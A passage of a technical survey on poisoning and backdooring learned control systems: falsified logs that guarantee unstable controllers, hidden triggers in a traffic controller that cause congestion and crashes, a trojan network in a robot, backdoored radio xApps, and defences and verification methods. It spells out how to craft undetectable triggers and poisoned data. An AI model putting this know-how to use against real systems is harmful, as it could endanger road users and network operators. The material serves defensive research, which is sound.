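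The indoor test with the robot dog used real cells, but it examined whether a language-model application could detect and explain the repeated handovers. In *GENESIS*, AI agents wrote the application that raises the handover margin, and the trial confirmed that the application's commands reached the base station in time to affect the next decision. The application follows a fixed rule, so the trial is evidence that agents can build a controller, but it did not test whether they can act as one.

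No published experiment appears to show how a mobile network run by language-model agents responds to false reports, or whether several such agents would reach stable behaviour when they share a resource. The closest test is the congestion control experiment in *CCA Reimagined*, which put a language model inside a network's feedback loop but had no attacker.

An agent that takes several seconds to reason adds that much delay to its feedback loop, and faster applications may have changed the network by the time it acts. Belter and Głąbowski point out that a decision can be sound when a controller makes it but become wrong because another controller has since changed the conditions it was based on.

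## Corrupting a controller before it is deployed

Data poisoning alters the data an engineer uses to build a controller, and it can make the loop unstable as soon as the controller starts running. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger activates in a trained controller, which otherwise works normally.

### A log that guarantees failure

Suppose an engineer does not know how a plant behaves, and so applies varied actions u to it and logs its state x. The plant obeys

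x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k),

where the matrix A describes what the plant does when left alone and B describes the effect of an action. From the log the engineer calculates a matrix of gains, K, and sets u = Kx, which turns the loop into x(k+1) = (A + BK) x(k). Each eigenvalue of A + BK is the factor by which one pattern of deviations grows or shrinks per step, so the loop is stable if every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size.

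Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026) proved in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* that an attacker who rewrites the log can guarantee that a controller designed from it will fail. The attacker alters the log so that the state matrix A appears to be A + δI, where I is the identity matrix, and the input matrix B appears unchanged. If |δ| is at least 2, every feedback gain K that stabilises the plant described by the false log destabilises the real one.

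The proof compares two sets of eigenvalues. The loop that the engineer sees in the log is the real loop plus δI, so each of its eigenvalues, μ, is a real eigenvalue, λ, plus δ. The engineer has made sure that |μ| is below 1. Therefore

|λ| = |μ − δ| ≥ |δ| − |μ| > 2 − 1 = 1.

This holds for every eigenvalue, so every pattern of deviations grows. The attacker only needs to know that the engineer will choose a K that stabilises the plant as it appears in the log, and does not need to know A, B or the engineer's method.

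With a single state, take a plant whose true coefficient is 0.5:

x(k+1) = 0.5 x(k) + u(k).

Without control, the real plant halves any deviation at each step. The coefficient in the false log is 2.5, so the engineer believes the plant is unstable and cancels the whole coefficient with u = −2.5x. The real loop then multiplies its state by 0.5 − 2.5 = −2 at each step, and a deviation of 1 becomes −2, 4, −8 and 16. A smaller gain does not help, because any gain that stabilises the plant in the log lies between 1.5 and 3.5, and these gains make the real plant multiply its state by between −1 and −3 at each step.

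The toy queue gives a similar result. Without feedback delay, its stability limit is a gain of 2. A log shifted by δ = 2 makes the queue's coefficient look like 3 instead of 1. A queue with a coefficient of 3 would need a gain between 2 and 4 to be stable, and every gain in that range is above the real queue's limit.

Digge and colleagues also proved that no smaller shift of this kind gives the same guarantee, because some controller then stabilises both plants. A smaller shift can still destabilise the loop. With δ = 1.5, the logged coefficient is 2. An engineer who cancels all of it gets a real coefficient of −1.5 and a diverging loop, while one who leaves 0.8 of it gets −0.7 and a stable loop. In the single-state case, an engineer who always cancels the full logged coefficient will fail at any shift larger than 1.

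### Making the false log

To produce the shift, the attacker adds δ times each recorded state to the state that follows it. If the plant above went from 10 to 5 with no action applied, the attacker changes the 5 to 25. This is enough when the log consists of separate before-and-after pairs. In one continuous recording, each state ends one pair and starts the next, so the same state would appear as 25 in the first pair and 5 in the second.

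Digge and colleagues therefore give a second method, which builds a whole false history step by step. In the example, the false history runs 10, 25, 62.5 and so on, as if the plant's coefficient had been 2.5. The attacker can do this without knowing A if the engineer's actions were varied enough, by adding and subtracting recorded steps to work out how the real plant would have responded to any state.

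They tested both methods on a simulated chemical reactor with four states and two inputs, using a log of 15 random actions and δ = −2. Each time, a standard design program reported that it had found a stabilising controller, but the simulated reactor diverged under it. When the researchers added random measurement errors of up to 0.05 to the log, all four eigenvalues were still outside the stable range. Heavier noise required a larger shift to move all four outside it, although one is enough to make a loop unstable.

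The false history fits a linear plant perfectly, so a check for internal consistency would not catch it. But it would look strange to anyone who knew the reactor. The paper's matrices imply that the fastest-growing part of the true record grows about 20-fold over the 15 steps, compared with nearly 1,000-fold for the false record.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem applies to linear plants whose full state the engineer can measure, and to controllers that multiply that state by fixed gains. The attacker must also be able to rewrite the log in transit or in storage.

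Operators might not test the controller on the real plant before relying on it. In the single-state example, a deviation of 1 grows past 1,000 within ten steps, or one second at the toy sender's pace, so even a short trial would expose the fault, but a trial on a live system could cause damage.

The size of the shift also makes the attack easier to detect. A queue that nobody acts on keeps its length, but the poisoned log would show it tripling ten times a second. An engineer who knew the speed of the link could reject that immediately. Feedback delay makes the attack even harder to hide. An engineer can fit a delayed loop into the theorem's form by counting recent actions as part of the state. Because the attack shifts every part of the state, it would then have to falsify the record of those actions, which the engineer chose and can check.

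Digge and colleagues suggest that an attacker might succeed with a smaller change by shifting only the patterns closest to instability. This would require a good guess at the controller the engineer will build, and they leave it to later work.

### Small changes chosen by optimisation

Five years earlier, Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, studied an attacker who makes only small changes to the logged data but knows how the engineer will calculate the controller from it. They mainly attacked virtual reference feedback tuning. In this method, the engineer specifies how the finished loop should respond, works out what error the controller would have received if the loop had already responded that way, and fits the controller to produce the logged actions from that error. The attacker searches for changes to the log that make the fitted controller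 as bad as possible when judged on the true data.

The simulations used a flexible mechanical transmission, a standard test problem, with 512 measurements per log. The table shows the percentage of 512 runs in which the finished control loop was unstable. Each limit on the attacker is a fraction of the corresponding signal's overall size.

| Engineer's test signal | Limit on changes to actions | Outputs changed by up to 1% | 2.3% | 3.7% | 5% | 5.7% |
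|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 10% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 13.9 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Single step | 20% | 47.1 | 29.7 | 19.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Random | 10% | 0 | 0 | 34.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Random | 20% | 0 | 1.8 | 54.7 | 84.2 | 88.9 |

Random noise of up to 20% in the actions hardly affected performance, so how the changes were targeted mattered more than their size. The attacker maximised the fitting error rather than instability, which may be why the single-step figures do not rise steadily as the allowed change increases.

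A varied test signal made instability far more likely here once the attacker could change the outputs by 3.7% or more, although such a signal normally helps an engineer, as it does an adaptive controller. Russo and Proutiere leave open whether informative data help the attacker in general.

The results also suggest an easy defence. When the attacker could change only the outputs, at most 0.2% of runs were unstable. The engineer chose the actions and can keep a separate copy of them, so checking the data against that copy would expose most of the attacks in the table.

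That defence may not carry over to other design methods. In an appendix, Russo and Proutiere attacked the reactor that Digge and colleagues later used, with its controller designed by a method from the same family. Very small changes to the recorded actions made the loop unstable, and a log of 50 measurements was easier to poison than one of 15. The limit applied to each measurement separately, so a longer log allowed a larger total change. Russo and Proutiere also mention preliminary results in which changes of about 0.001 to the outputs alone were enough, but they give no details. An attacker who knows the design method may need only a tiny fraction of the change that the theorem requires, but has no guarantee of success if the engineer uses a different method.

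### True measurements of an altered plant

Data can also mislead a learner even if no measurement is falsified. *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (Fotiadis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2025) uses this as a defence. The attacker does not know the plant, so it records the plant's behaviour to learn the most damaging feedback to apply. The defender, who does know the plant, adds extra feedback during the recording and removes it afterwards. The attacker therefore learns the best attack on the plant as modified by the extra feedback, which is no longer present when the attack begins.

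In a one-state example, dx/dt = −x + a, and the attacker chooses K in a = Kx to maximise the integral of x² − 2a². The best K is about 0.29. If the defender doubles the damping during the recording, so that dx/dt = −2x + a, the attacker learns a K of about 0.13. This happens whatever learning method the attacker uses, because the defender has changed the plant itself. In simulations of a benchmark aircraft, the attacker likewise learned a less harmful attack.

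Fotiadis and colleagues point out that the roles can be reversed, with an attacker adding feedback while an engineer gathers data. They consider this problem mathematically easier. Comparing the log with a backup copy would not expose the attack, because every entry is a correct measurement. The attacker would need to know the plant well and be able to act on it during the recording. The stated aim is a poor controller, which may still be stable.

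None of these three papers tests a communication network. The risk is most direct when engineers calculate a controller's gains from a log, as in Åström and Murray's web server example.

### A backdoor that brings back traffic waves

Vehicle traffic can oscillate without an attacker. In one experiment, drivers spaced evenly around a circular track tried to hold the same steady speed, but small deviations soon grew into stop-and-go waves. Drivers react late and then brake harder to compensate, which combines feedback delay with high gain. A later field experiment removed the waves by controlling a single automated car with a simple hand-written rule, and other researchers then trained a neural network to do the same in simulation.

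In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) put a backdoor into such a network. They simulated 21 vehicles, one of them automated, on a single-lane ring 230 metres long. The controller set the automated car's acceleration based on the speed and position of that car and the one in front. Training rewarded it for keeping all the vehicles close to a target speed and avoiding sudden changes. When the researchers switched on the clean controller after 100 seconds, it removed the traffic waves in about 50 seconds and left the vehicles moving at a nearly uniform 3.8 metres per second.

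To plant the backdoor, the researchers recorded 80,000 pairs of observations and actions from the clean controller, added 800 pairs in which a trigger led to a harmful action, and retrained the network on the mixture. The triggers were combinations of two speeds and a gap, which an attacker can produce by driving the car in front.

The triggers had to be physically possible and cause trouble. For congestion, the researchers chose moments when the automated car was moving fairly fast and the car behind was so close that its driver would have to brake hard. They also kept the triggers close to everyday values. A typical one had the automated car at 3.94 metres per second, the car in front at 3.35, and their positions 12.3 metres apart, compared with an average spacing of about 11 metres on this ring. This trigger's distance from typical values, adjusted for how speeds and gaps normally vary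 together, was 15.5, well within the limit of 27.0 that contained 99% of the genuine data.

In the congestion test, the car in front slowed slightly at 155 seconds. The automated car braked at 2.1 metres per second squared, where the clean controller would have accelerated gently. Five seconds later a second trigger made it speed up again. By about 180 seconds the waves had returned, and some vehicles stopped.

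The attacker did not have to generate this oscillation, because human drivers on the ring produce the waves by themselves and the automated car is meant to suppress them. Wang and colleagues do not describe a test in which the triggers stopped and the controller had time to recover, so the congestion might have cleared within a minute.

A second backdoor caused collisions, which an attacker could use for insurance claims because the driver behind usually gets the blame. In one run, the automated car was travelling at 3.99 metres per second, 2.17 metres behind one travelling at 2.23. The clean controller braked sharply in this situation, but the backdoored one accelerated at 0.78 metres per second squared, which closes that gap in about a second, and hit the car in front. The attack caused a crash in all 20 runs with different starting traffic. The two cars blocked the lane and stopped everything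 behind them, and the blockage lasted after the trigger had gone. In a two-lane version, the crash blocked one lane and set off waves in the other.

Ordinary testing would have missed the backdoor, because without a trigger the backdoored controller's total reward averaged 468.2, compared with 469.2 for the clean one. Penalising large weights during training, a common way to stop a network from memorising odd examples, did not prevent the attack.

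The researchers also tried two existing detection methods, which look for differences in how a network processes genuine and poisoned samples. Neither could separate the two. One method groups the samples into two clusters and scores how distinct they are, and it gave 0.75 for the poisoned data and 0.74 for genuine data. The defender in these tests even had the poisoned training set to examine, which a company buying a finished controller would not have.

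Normal traffic might set off an everyday trigger by chance and reveal the backdoor. The nearly unchanged reward suggests that this seldom happened on the ring, but traffic varies much less in a simulation with 21 similar vehicles than on a real road.

### A hidden network in a robot

An attacker who can tamper with a software update can corrupt a controller without retraining it. In *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Younesi, Lucia and Youssef (2026) left the controller of a simulated two-wheeled robot unchanged and ran a second, smaller network beside it. The small network receives the robot's position, heading and destination, and outputs a number that multiplies both wheel speeds. That number is close to 1 except in a 20 by 20 centimetre square around the charging station.

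In one version, the multiplier fell to about 0 in the square, and the robot stopped a few centimetres short of the charging point, as if it had broken down. In the other, the multiplier rose to 10, and the robot suddenly accelerated. Multiplying the speed by ten also multiplies the loop gain by ten, but the original controller corrects only 4% of the remaining forward distance per step, so the correction rises to 40%, still far below the stability limit. The likely result is therefore a collision rather than a growing oscillation.

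Younesi and colleagues measured how far the multiplier differed from 1 as a share of its full range. Outside the square, the average was 1.1% for the stopping attack and 3.4% for the accelerating one. The accelerating attack's multiplier ranged from 1 to 10, so it was off by about 0.3 on average. Unless most of that error occurred at the edge of the square, a careful test of the robot's normal speed could have revealed the problem. Younesi and colleagues did not test any defences.

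### Filtering triggers out of radio reports

A mobile operator may buy a trained xApp because training its own is expensive, but it then cannot inspect or retrain the one it bought. *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) proposes cleaning the reports before such an xApp receives them.

Normal radio measurements tend to move together. Suppose an application receives reports of two measurements, which are always equal in normal reports, such as (5, 5) or (3, 3). If an attacker adds the trigger (1, −1) to (5, 5), the report becomes (6, 4). The defence replaces it with the nearest normal report, (5, 5), which removes the trigger. If the trigger is (−2, −2) instead, the report becomes (3, 3), which is already normal, so the defence leaves it unchanged.

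The real version works on 160 numbers, made up of eight measurements at 20 moments. From clean recordings it finds the 20 directions in which the reports vary most, and it removes everything outside them:

cleaned report = m + UUᵀ(s − m),

where s is the incoming report, m is the average clean report and the columns of U are the 20 directions. If the removed part is unusually large, the system raises an alarm.

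The researchers trained applications with four known kinds of backdoor and tested them on recorded network data. When the triggers lay entirely outside the normal directions, cleaning restored all the lost performance. The alarm score was higher for a triggered report than for a clean one at least 98% of the time. The next table shows the results when the attacker instead lowered data rates and raised error rates in the reports without that restriction. The researchers also tried an alternative, an autoencoder, which is a neural network trained to compress clean reports and rebuild them.

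| Backdoor | Share of trigger outside normal directions | Performance restored by cleaning | Performance restored by autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0% | 100% |

The alarm did little better than chance on the last two backdoors. An attacker who knows about this defence would choose a trigger made of normal-looking reports, as Wang and colleagues did with speeds and gaps. A small neural network distinguished triggered reports from clean ones perfectly, but it had learned from examples of both, and an operator would not normally have examples of an unknown trigger.

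The defence's clean recordings must not contain triggered reports. When these made up 10% of the recordings, the share of performance restored for BadRL dropped from 99.9% to zero, because the defence had learned to treat the trigger as normal.

The test was also easy in that the application had only two actions, one that maintained service and one that harmed it, and the first was always right. A filter that replaced every report with the average would probably have scored just as well. This may be why reducing the clean data from 2,048 samples to eight made no difference. Uddin and colleagues have not yet tried the defence on a live controller, where a filter that removes too much could make the application slow to react to real changes.

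### Searching for the trigger

Defenders can also look for the trigger before deployment. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) treats this search as a planning problem. The trigger may be a sequence of actions by another user of the system. The program tries such sequences in a simulator and scores each by how much the controller's performance drops, so it doesn't need to look inside the controller. It sometimes picks the next action at random and otherwise tries one close to the most damaging action found so far.

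They tested it on a simulated mobile network, using backdoors that varied in how readily they responded to their triggers. Each search ran for up to 1,000 simulated episodes, and the table gives the percentage of searches that found at least one working trigger. PolicyCleanse is an earlier method that trains a second neural network to set off the backdoor in the controller.

| How often the trigger works | Plan2Cleanse | PolicyCleanse | Random search |
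|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always | 94% | 95% | 1% |
| Moderately often | 91% | 48% | 2% |
| Rarely | 74% | 12% | 2% |

The search found no triggers in controllers without a backdoor. Repeating the search should help find the rarest triggers. If two independent searches each had a 74% chance of finding a trigger, at least one would succeed about 93% of the time. Detection was harder for phones close to a base station, where a strong signal hid the effect of the trigger.

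Once the program has found a trigger, it can also protect the running controller. When another party's action comes close to a known trigger, the program simulates 50 short alternatives and replaces the controller's action with the best one. This kept the average data rate above 11.5 gigabytes per second, compared with 12.1 for a clean controller. Simulating the alternatives and choosing one took 26 milliseconds on a desktop computer with a graphics card. That is fast enough for an xApp that has up to a second to respond, but too slow for one that must respond in 10 milliseconds.

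Finding a trigger does not guarantee a good repair. In a contest between simulated four-legged robots, the search found a trigger 95% of the time, but the protected controller won 31% of its matches, compared with 40% for one PolicyCleanse had retrained.

The method works only if the simulator can reproduce the trigger conditions. A simulated road with a car in front could in principle reproduce the speeds and gaps that Wang and colleagues used, although Chen, Chin and colleagues did not test vehicle traffic. The robot's backdoor depends on one small square of floor, so repeating a search that never sends the robot there will not find it.

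## Searching for failures and proving their absence

A search for instability can show that a control loop fails from some starting state, but not that it recovers from all of them. Searches for backdoor triggers have a similar limit. Proving that the loop always recovers requires equations for the system being controlled, and engineers seldom have exact equations for a real network.

### The worst starting state

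Researchers in image recognition look for small changes to a photograph that make a classifier misread it. They calculate the gradient, which is the direction of change that raises the classifier's error fastest, take a step in that direction and repeat. Havens, Keivan and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting PGD Attacks for Stability Analysis of Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems*, applied this method, projected gradient descent, to feedback loops. They replaced the photograph with the starting state ξ, measured from the operating point, and the error with the squared distance from the operating point after T steps. If g_T(ξ) is the state that the loop reaches after T steps, the problem is to

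maximise ‖g_T(ξ)‖² over every ξ with ‖ξ‖ ≤ r.

The program picks a random starting state and simulates T steps. It calculates which change to the starting state would increase the final distance fastest, and moves the state in that direction. If the new starting state is further out than r, the program moves it back to distance r. It repeats this for several rounds, ideally from several random starts. If the largest final distance is within a small threshold, the program tries a larger r, and otherwise a smaller one, until it has narrowed down the largest r for which it finds no failure.

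An engineer with the equations for the plant and the controller can calculate the gradient directly. Without those equations, the program can estimate the gradient by nudging each component of the starting state in turn and simulating again, which takes n + 1 runs for a system with n state variables.

A loop with one state shows what the search is looking for. In

dx/dt = −x + x³,

the state returns to zero from any start between −1 and 1, and runs away from any start beyond them. A start at 0.99 shrinks to 0.05 within five seconds, while a start at 1.01 grows without limit in just under two. The bisection therefore closes in on r = 1. The length of the run matters, though. After only one second, a start at 0.9 is still at 0.6, so a short run would count it as a failure. If the run is very long, every good start ends almost exactly at zero, and the gradient is too small to guide the search.

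Havens and colleagues tested the search on a version of this system with up to 1,000 states, for which the true region of attraction is known. The estimated radius was close to the true one but usually slightly too large. The largest case took less than four hours on a laptop, whereas an older algebraic method has difficulty with more than about ten states.

The search was also run on pendulums balanced by neural networks. One network took two camera images, or 42,336 numbers, as input, but each gradient took only three simulations because the pendulum has just two states. For a pole balanced on a cart, the search gave a radius of 0.18 for a controller that measured the state directly and 0.28 for one that used images. Both estimates included some starting states from which the system did not recover. The search missed them either because it stopped at a local peak or because its test of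 recovery after T steps was too crude.

If the search finds a state within r from which the loop never returns, that one simulation disproves the claim that the region of attraction extends to r, though the operating point may still be stable against smaller disturbances. A loop that is still far from the operating point after T steps may be returning slowly, so the simulation has to continue. If the search finds no such state, one may still exist, so the claim remains unproven.

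This search also covers only one push, at the start. An attacker who interferes at each of T steps has T times as many numbers to choose, and Havens and colleagues expected this to be difficult for the method. CCLab and AdvNet instead searched over whole sequences of network conditions, using a trained adversary and a genetic algorithm. In *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions*, Ware, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a genetic algorithm to find settings in which different congestion controllers harm each other. In 300 experiments, it found harm about as severe as a systematic sweep found in 3,500.

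### Three kinds of certificate

A certificate is a function, together with an inequality, that proves a property for every state in some set. The toy queue can illustrate three kinds. Let x be its distance from the target, and let a neural network π choose the correction, with no feedback delay:

x(k+1) = x(k) − π(x(k)) + w(k)

Here w is a disturbance. Suppose the correction is always between 0.4 and 1.2 times the deviation.

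A Lyapunov certificate sets w to zero and requires

V(x − π(x)) < V(x) for every x ≠ 0 with V(x) ≤ ρ.

With V = x², this holds whenever π(x)/x is between 0 and 2, so the network passes for any ρ. Checking every state is hard because a network with several inputs has infinitely many. Programs such as α,β-CROWN divide the set into boxes and calculate a lower bound on the fall in V for each box. If the bound is not positive, the program splits the box and tries again. The work can grow very fast with the number of state variables. Dividing each variable's range into ten gives 100 boxes for two variables and ten billion for ten.

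A Lyapunov certificate usually covers only part of the region of attraction. Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction*, avoid this by training a neural model of a system together with a function V that satisfies

dV/dt = −(1 − V²) × φ(x),

where φ is positive away from the operating point and V approaches 1 at the edge of the region. The region is then exactly the set where V is below 1. In the example with x³, V = x² meets the condition. The guarantee applies to the trained model, so its value for the real system depends on how accurate the model is.

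The second kind of certificate replaces the network with a quadratic constraint, an inequality that the network's input and output always satisfy. For the queue it is

(π − 0.4x)(1.2x − π) ≥ 0.

The engineer then looks for a number λ ≥ 0 that makes

(x − π)² − x² + λ(π − 0.4x)(1.2x − π) < 0

for all x and π that are not both zero. With λ = 2, the left side equals −(π − 0.6x)² − 0.6x², which is always negative. V therefore falls by at least 0.6x² per step. The true minimum is 0.64x², so the proof loses a little precision by ignoring everything about the network except its range.

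For a real network, engineers write one such constraint per neuron and solve the resulting matrix inequality by computer. Harting and colleagues note that with many neurons this takes a lot of computation and is prone to numerical problems, and that the certified regions are generally too small.

The method loses more precision when feedback is delayed. With one step of delay, it can certify the queue if the correction is between 0.4 and about 0.93 times the measured deviation. If that ratio is constant, the true upper limit is 1. The limits differ partly because the certificate also covers a ratio that changes at every step, which an attacker might be able to arrange.

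Dissipativity brings the disturbance back in. The requirement is

V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) ≤ γ² w(k)² − x(k)².

Adding this up over time gives

sum of x² ≤ γ² × (sum of w²) + V(x(0)),

so γ limits how much the loop can amplify a disturbance. For the queue without delay, V = 2.5x² and γ = 2.5 satisfy the inequality. No smaller γ would do, because a steady disturbance of 2 packets per step holds the queue 5 packets from its target when the correction is at its weakest. By the small-gain theorem, an attacker who feeds back a multiple of x needs a gain of at least 1/2.5 = 0.4, which is just enough to cancel the weakest correction.

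In *Connecting Lyapunov Control Theory to Adversarial Attacks*, Rahnama, Nguyen and Raff (2019) used a related property, passivity, to limit how much a change to an image classifier's input can grow as it passes through the layers. Their attacker could only shift every input by the same amount. The result limits the error in one classification and does not involve a feedback loop.

### Training a controller with its certificate

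Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, trained a neural controller and its function V together. They required that the state never leave the region where V ≤ ρ and that the dissipativity inequality hold inside it. During training, a gradient search looks for combinations of state and disturbance that violate either condition, and the training then adjusts the controller and V to repair the worst violations. When the search finds no violations for several rounds in a row, the program enlarges the region and continues.

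By the end of training, the search has stopped finding failures, but this does not prove that none exist. α,β-CROWN therefore checks the finished pair and finds the largest ρ for which it can prove both conditions.

The plant was an upright pendulum, and the controller had eight neurons. The loop had four states, counting the controller's memory. A disturbance of up to a tenth of the motor's maximum torque acted on the pendulum, and the required γ was 100. Another experiment had no outside disturbance, but the torque could differ from the command by up to 25%. The table gives the area of the certified range of angles and speeds, in radians times radians per second.

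| Method | Area with disturbance | Minutes | Area with uncertain torque | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic constraints, original controller | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| α,β-CROWN, original controller and V | 8.2 | 9 | 6.0 | 21 |
| α,β-CROWN, trained V only | 10.8 | 36 | 7.1 | 106 |
| α,β-CROWN, trained controller and V | 12.5 | 32 | 8.1 | 115 |

The paper's headline figure is a region 78 times larger than quadratic constraints could certify. Most of the gain comes from the better checking program, which made the region 51 times larger before any training. Training the controller and V then enlarged it by a further factor of about 1.5.

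The limit of γ = 100 is also loose. If the largest disturbance, 0.075 newton-metres, acted constantly, the inequality would allow a typical deviation of 7.5, combining angle in radians and speed in radians per second. If all of it were angle, that would be more than a full turn. The certificate's proof that the pendulum never leaves the region is more useful.

The experiment also compares search with proof on the same controller. For the fully trained pair with a disturbance, the gradient search found no failure in an area of 13.1, and the proof covered 12.5. The true area for that V lies between the two. This narrow gap is encouraging, but it comes from a system with four states and exactly known equations.

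### Verification inside Canopy's training

No equations describe the internet as exactly as the equations of motion describe a pendulum, so researchers have mostly verified the controller alone. Canopy, which Yang, Saxena and colleagues first called C3, verifies the controller during training. Earlier tools gave only a yes or no on a finished controller, and if it failed, the designer had to train another without knowing whether it would pass.

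Canopy starts from Orca, whose neural network multiplies the window that Cubic sets. At each training step, the verifier takes a range of possible queueing delays and calculates, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain every window the controller could choose. For example, if a neuron computes a − b and both inputs lie between 0 and 1, its output lies between −1 and 1.

That range can be much too wide. If a and b both equal the same delay, the true output is always 0, but the calculation treats a and b as unrelated. Splitting the delays into five parts, as Canopy does in training, and treating each separately narrows the output to between −0.2 and 0.2. A certificate may still fail just because the calculated range is too wide, but one that passes is a proof.

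The verifier's score is the share of the calculated range that meets the requirement. If the window must not shrink and its change could be anything from −10 to +30 packets, the score is 30/40, or 0.75. Training then maximises

0.75 × Orca's usual reward + 0.25 × the verifier's score.

A partial score shows the learner which changes bring it closer to a proof, even when it is far from one. Yang and colleagues trained one controller on the two delay requirements and another on the noise requirement. To test the controllers, they divided each range into 50 parts and counted a step as certified only if all 50 passed.

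| Requirement | Range of inputs | Steps fully certified | Comparison with Orca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window must not grow | Recent delays all between 0.75 and 1, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 50–66% | 2.2 to 3.6 times as many |
| Window must not shrink | Recent delays all between 0 and 0.25 | 62–71% | 1.8 to 6.5 times as many |
| Window must not change by more than 1% | Measured delay wrong by up to 5% | 44–70% | under 5% of steps for Orca |

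The certified share is well below 100%. It also depends on the connection, because the verifier treats only the delay as a range and fixes throughput, loss and the other inputs at the values measured at that moment. The verifier therefore does not cover attacks that change loss as well as delay.

The training improved performance on the 22 bandwidth traces. Canopy's 95th-percentile delay was 7–38% lower than Orca's with small buffers and 29–78% lower with large ones. But on highly variable links with large buffers, Canopy used 7.5% less of the capacity than Orca. With up to 5% random noise in the measured delay, the controller trained for noise lost at most 2% of its utilisation, compared with 18% for Orca. Verification made training almost five times slower.

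Yang and colleagues trained Orca in the ordinary way, recording the verifier's score but not using it in training. The score fell as the reward rose, so ordinary training was making the controller less likely to meet the delay requirements.

A controller that met both delay requirements everywhere could still be unstable. For example, a sender might cut its window by 1.2 packets for every packet by which the queue exceeded its target one step earlier, and enlarge it by the same rule when the queue was too short. This sender meets both requirements, because it never enlarges the window when the measured delay is high or shrinks it when the delay is low. But the queue grows and shrinks with the window, so this is the toy loop with g = 1.2 and one step of delay, which diverges. Yang and colleagues say that Canopy cannot yet handle requirements on a sequence of actions, because these would need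 a model of how the network responds.

### Other checks of network controllers

Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) presented the tool whiRL in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* and used it to check learned controllers for congestion control, video streaming and job scheduling. The tool proved that the controllers met some natural requirements and found specific situations in which they broke others.

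Checking a controller over a limited number of steps can miss failures, just as a search can. A proof that nothing goes wrong in ten steps does not rule out a failure at the eleventh. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced a second version of whiRL that uses k-induction to remove this limit. The tool proves that the first k steps are safe and that any k consecutive safe steps are followed by another safe step. Together, these proofs cover a run of any length. The researchers also used the tool to prove that Aurora eventually does something desirable, which no check of a fixed number of steps can establish. This guarantee is closer to stability than Canopy's requirements are, but a sender that eventually raises its rate can still oscillate.

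Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, asked how differently a controller can act on two nearly identical inputs. Earlier tools had mostly checked small changes around individual inputs that an engineer picked. Their tool, diffRL, runs two copies of the controller and requires

difference between π(x) and π(x + s) ≤ d

for every input x in a chosen range and every small change s. It turns this into separate questions, one for each pair of actions that would break the rule. If a controller chooses among 30 levels and a jump of 16 or more is unacceptable, there are 210 such pairs. Three verification programs work on each question for up to ten minutes.

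The most striking failure was in CMARS, a learned controller that divides radio capacity among groups of mobile users. In a lightly loaded network, it gave a group 3 resource blocks, but it gave the same group 29 when its inputs changed by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The local gain is very high, and an attacker would need little access to exploit it. Zangooei and colleagues did not run the controller in a loop, so they did not establish whether the allocation would keep jumping or settle after one wrong decision.

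They also checked Pensieve, a learned controller that chooses among six levels of video quality. One requirement was that a small rise in measured throughput should never lower the quality by three levels or more. The programs reached a result on most checks when each input could vary over the middle 60–80% of its range, but ran out of time more often when the inputs could take any value. A version with about 27,000 parameters had 45% fewer time-outs than one with 103,000, and earned almost the same reward in training. Designers who want a proof may therefore do better with a smaller network.

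Verification programs can also limit which controllers engineers can check. Many cannot handle the smooth activation function in the original Aurora, so Zangooei and colleagues used a version retrained with a simpler function. The retrained version performed about as well, but a proof about it does not apply to the original.

### Variable delay, many senders and continued learning

The stability certificates above cover small plants with known equations, and the network proofs cover a few properties of one controller. No published work appears to combine the two into a stability proof for a learned controller on a realistic network.

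Delay makes the problem larger because measurements still on their way are part of the state. A sender that acts ten times a second with half a second of delay adds five past measurements to each quantity it uses. If the delay also varies, a separate proof for each possible delay is not enough. The toy loop with a gain of 0.6 is stable at a constant delay of zero, one or two steps. But suppose an attacker can hold reports back, so that the measurements are 0, 1, 2 and 2 steps old in turn, and then repeats the pattern:

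| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from target (packets) | 10 | 4 | −2 | −8 | −10.4 | 10.8 |

The swing grows by 4% every four steps, even though every report is accurate and at most two steps old. A certificate for variable delay requires a single function V that decreases for every order of delays. This attack applies better to controllers that receive separate reports, as in mobile networks, than to senders that measure the delay themselves.

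Proofs about one sender also do not cover the behaviour of other senders. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) reports that Aurora was trained with one sender, one receiver and one link, mostly with little congestion. The paper examined Aurora under heavier congestion, but that is still different from sharing a link with many other learned senders. Checking all the senders' states together would quickly become impossible.

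Dissipativity may offer a way round this problem, because engineers can certify a gain limit for each part separately and then combine the limits with the small-gain theorem. Kelly's stability conditions for hand-written congestion control cover networks of many senders, at least for small disturbances. For learned senders, the approach would need a proven gain limit for each controller and for the network between them, and nobody seems to have proved these yet.

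Continued learning can invalidate a proof. Zangooei and colleagues checked Pensieve at successive stages of training and found that it later failed some requirements it had provably met earlier. A controller that learns while it runs would need a new proof after each update, which could take too long. The final check of Junnarkar and colleagues' pendulum took 26 minutes, while PCC Vivace can change its rate after a few round trips. The alternative is to treat everything the controller can adjust as part of the state, as classical adaptive control does with its gains. For the smaller version of Pensieve, that would mean about 27,000 state variables, compared with four for the pendulum.

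## Safeguards while the system runs

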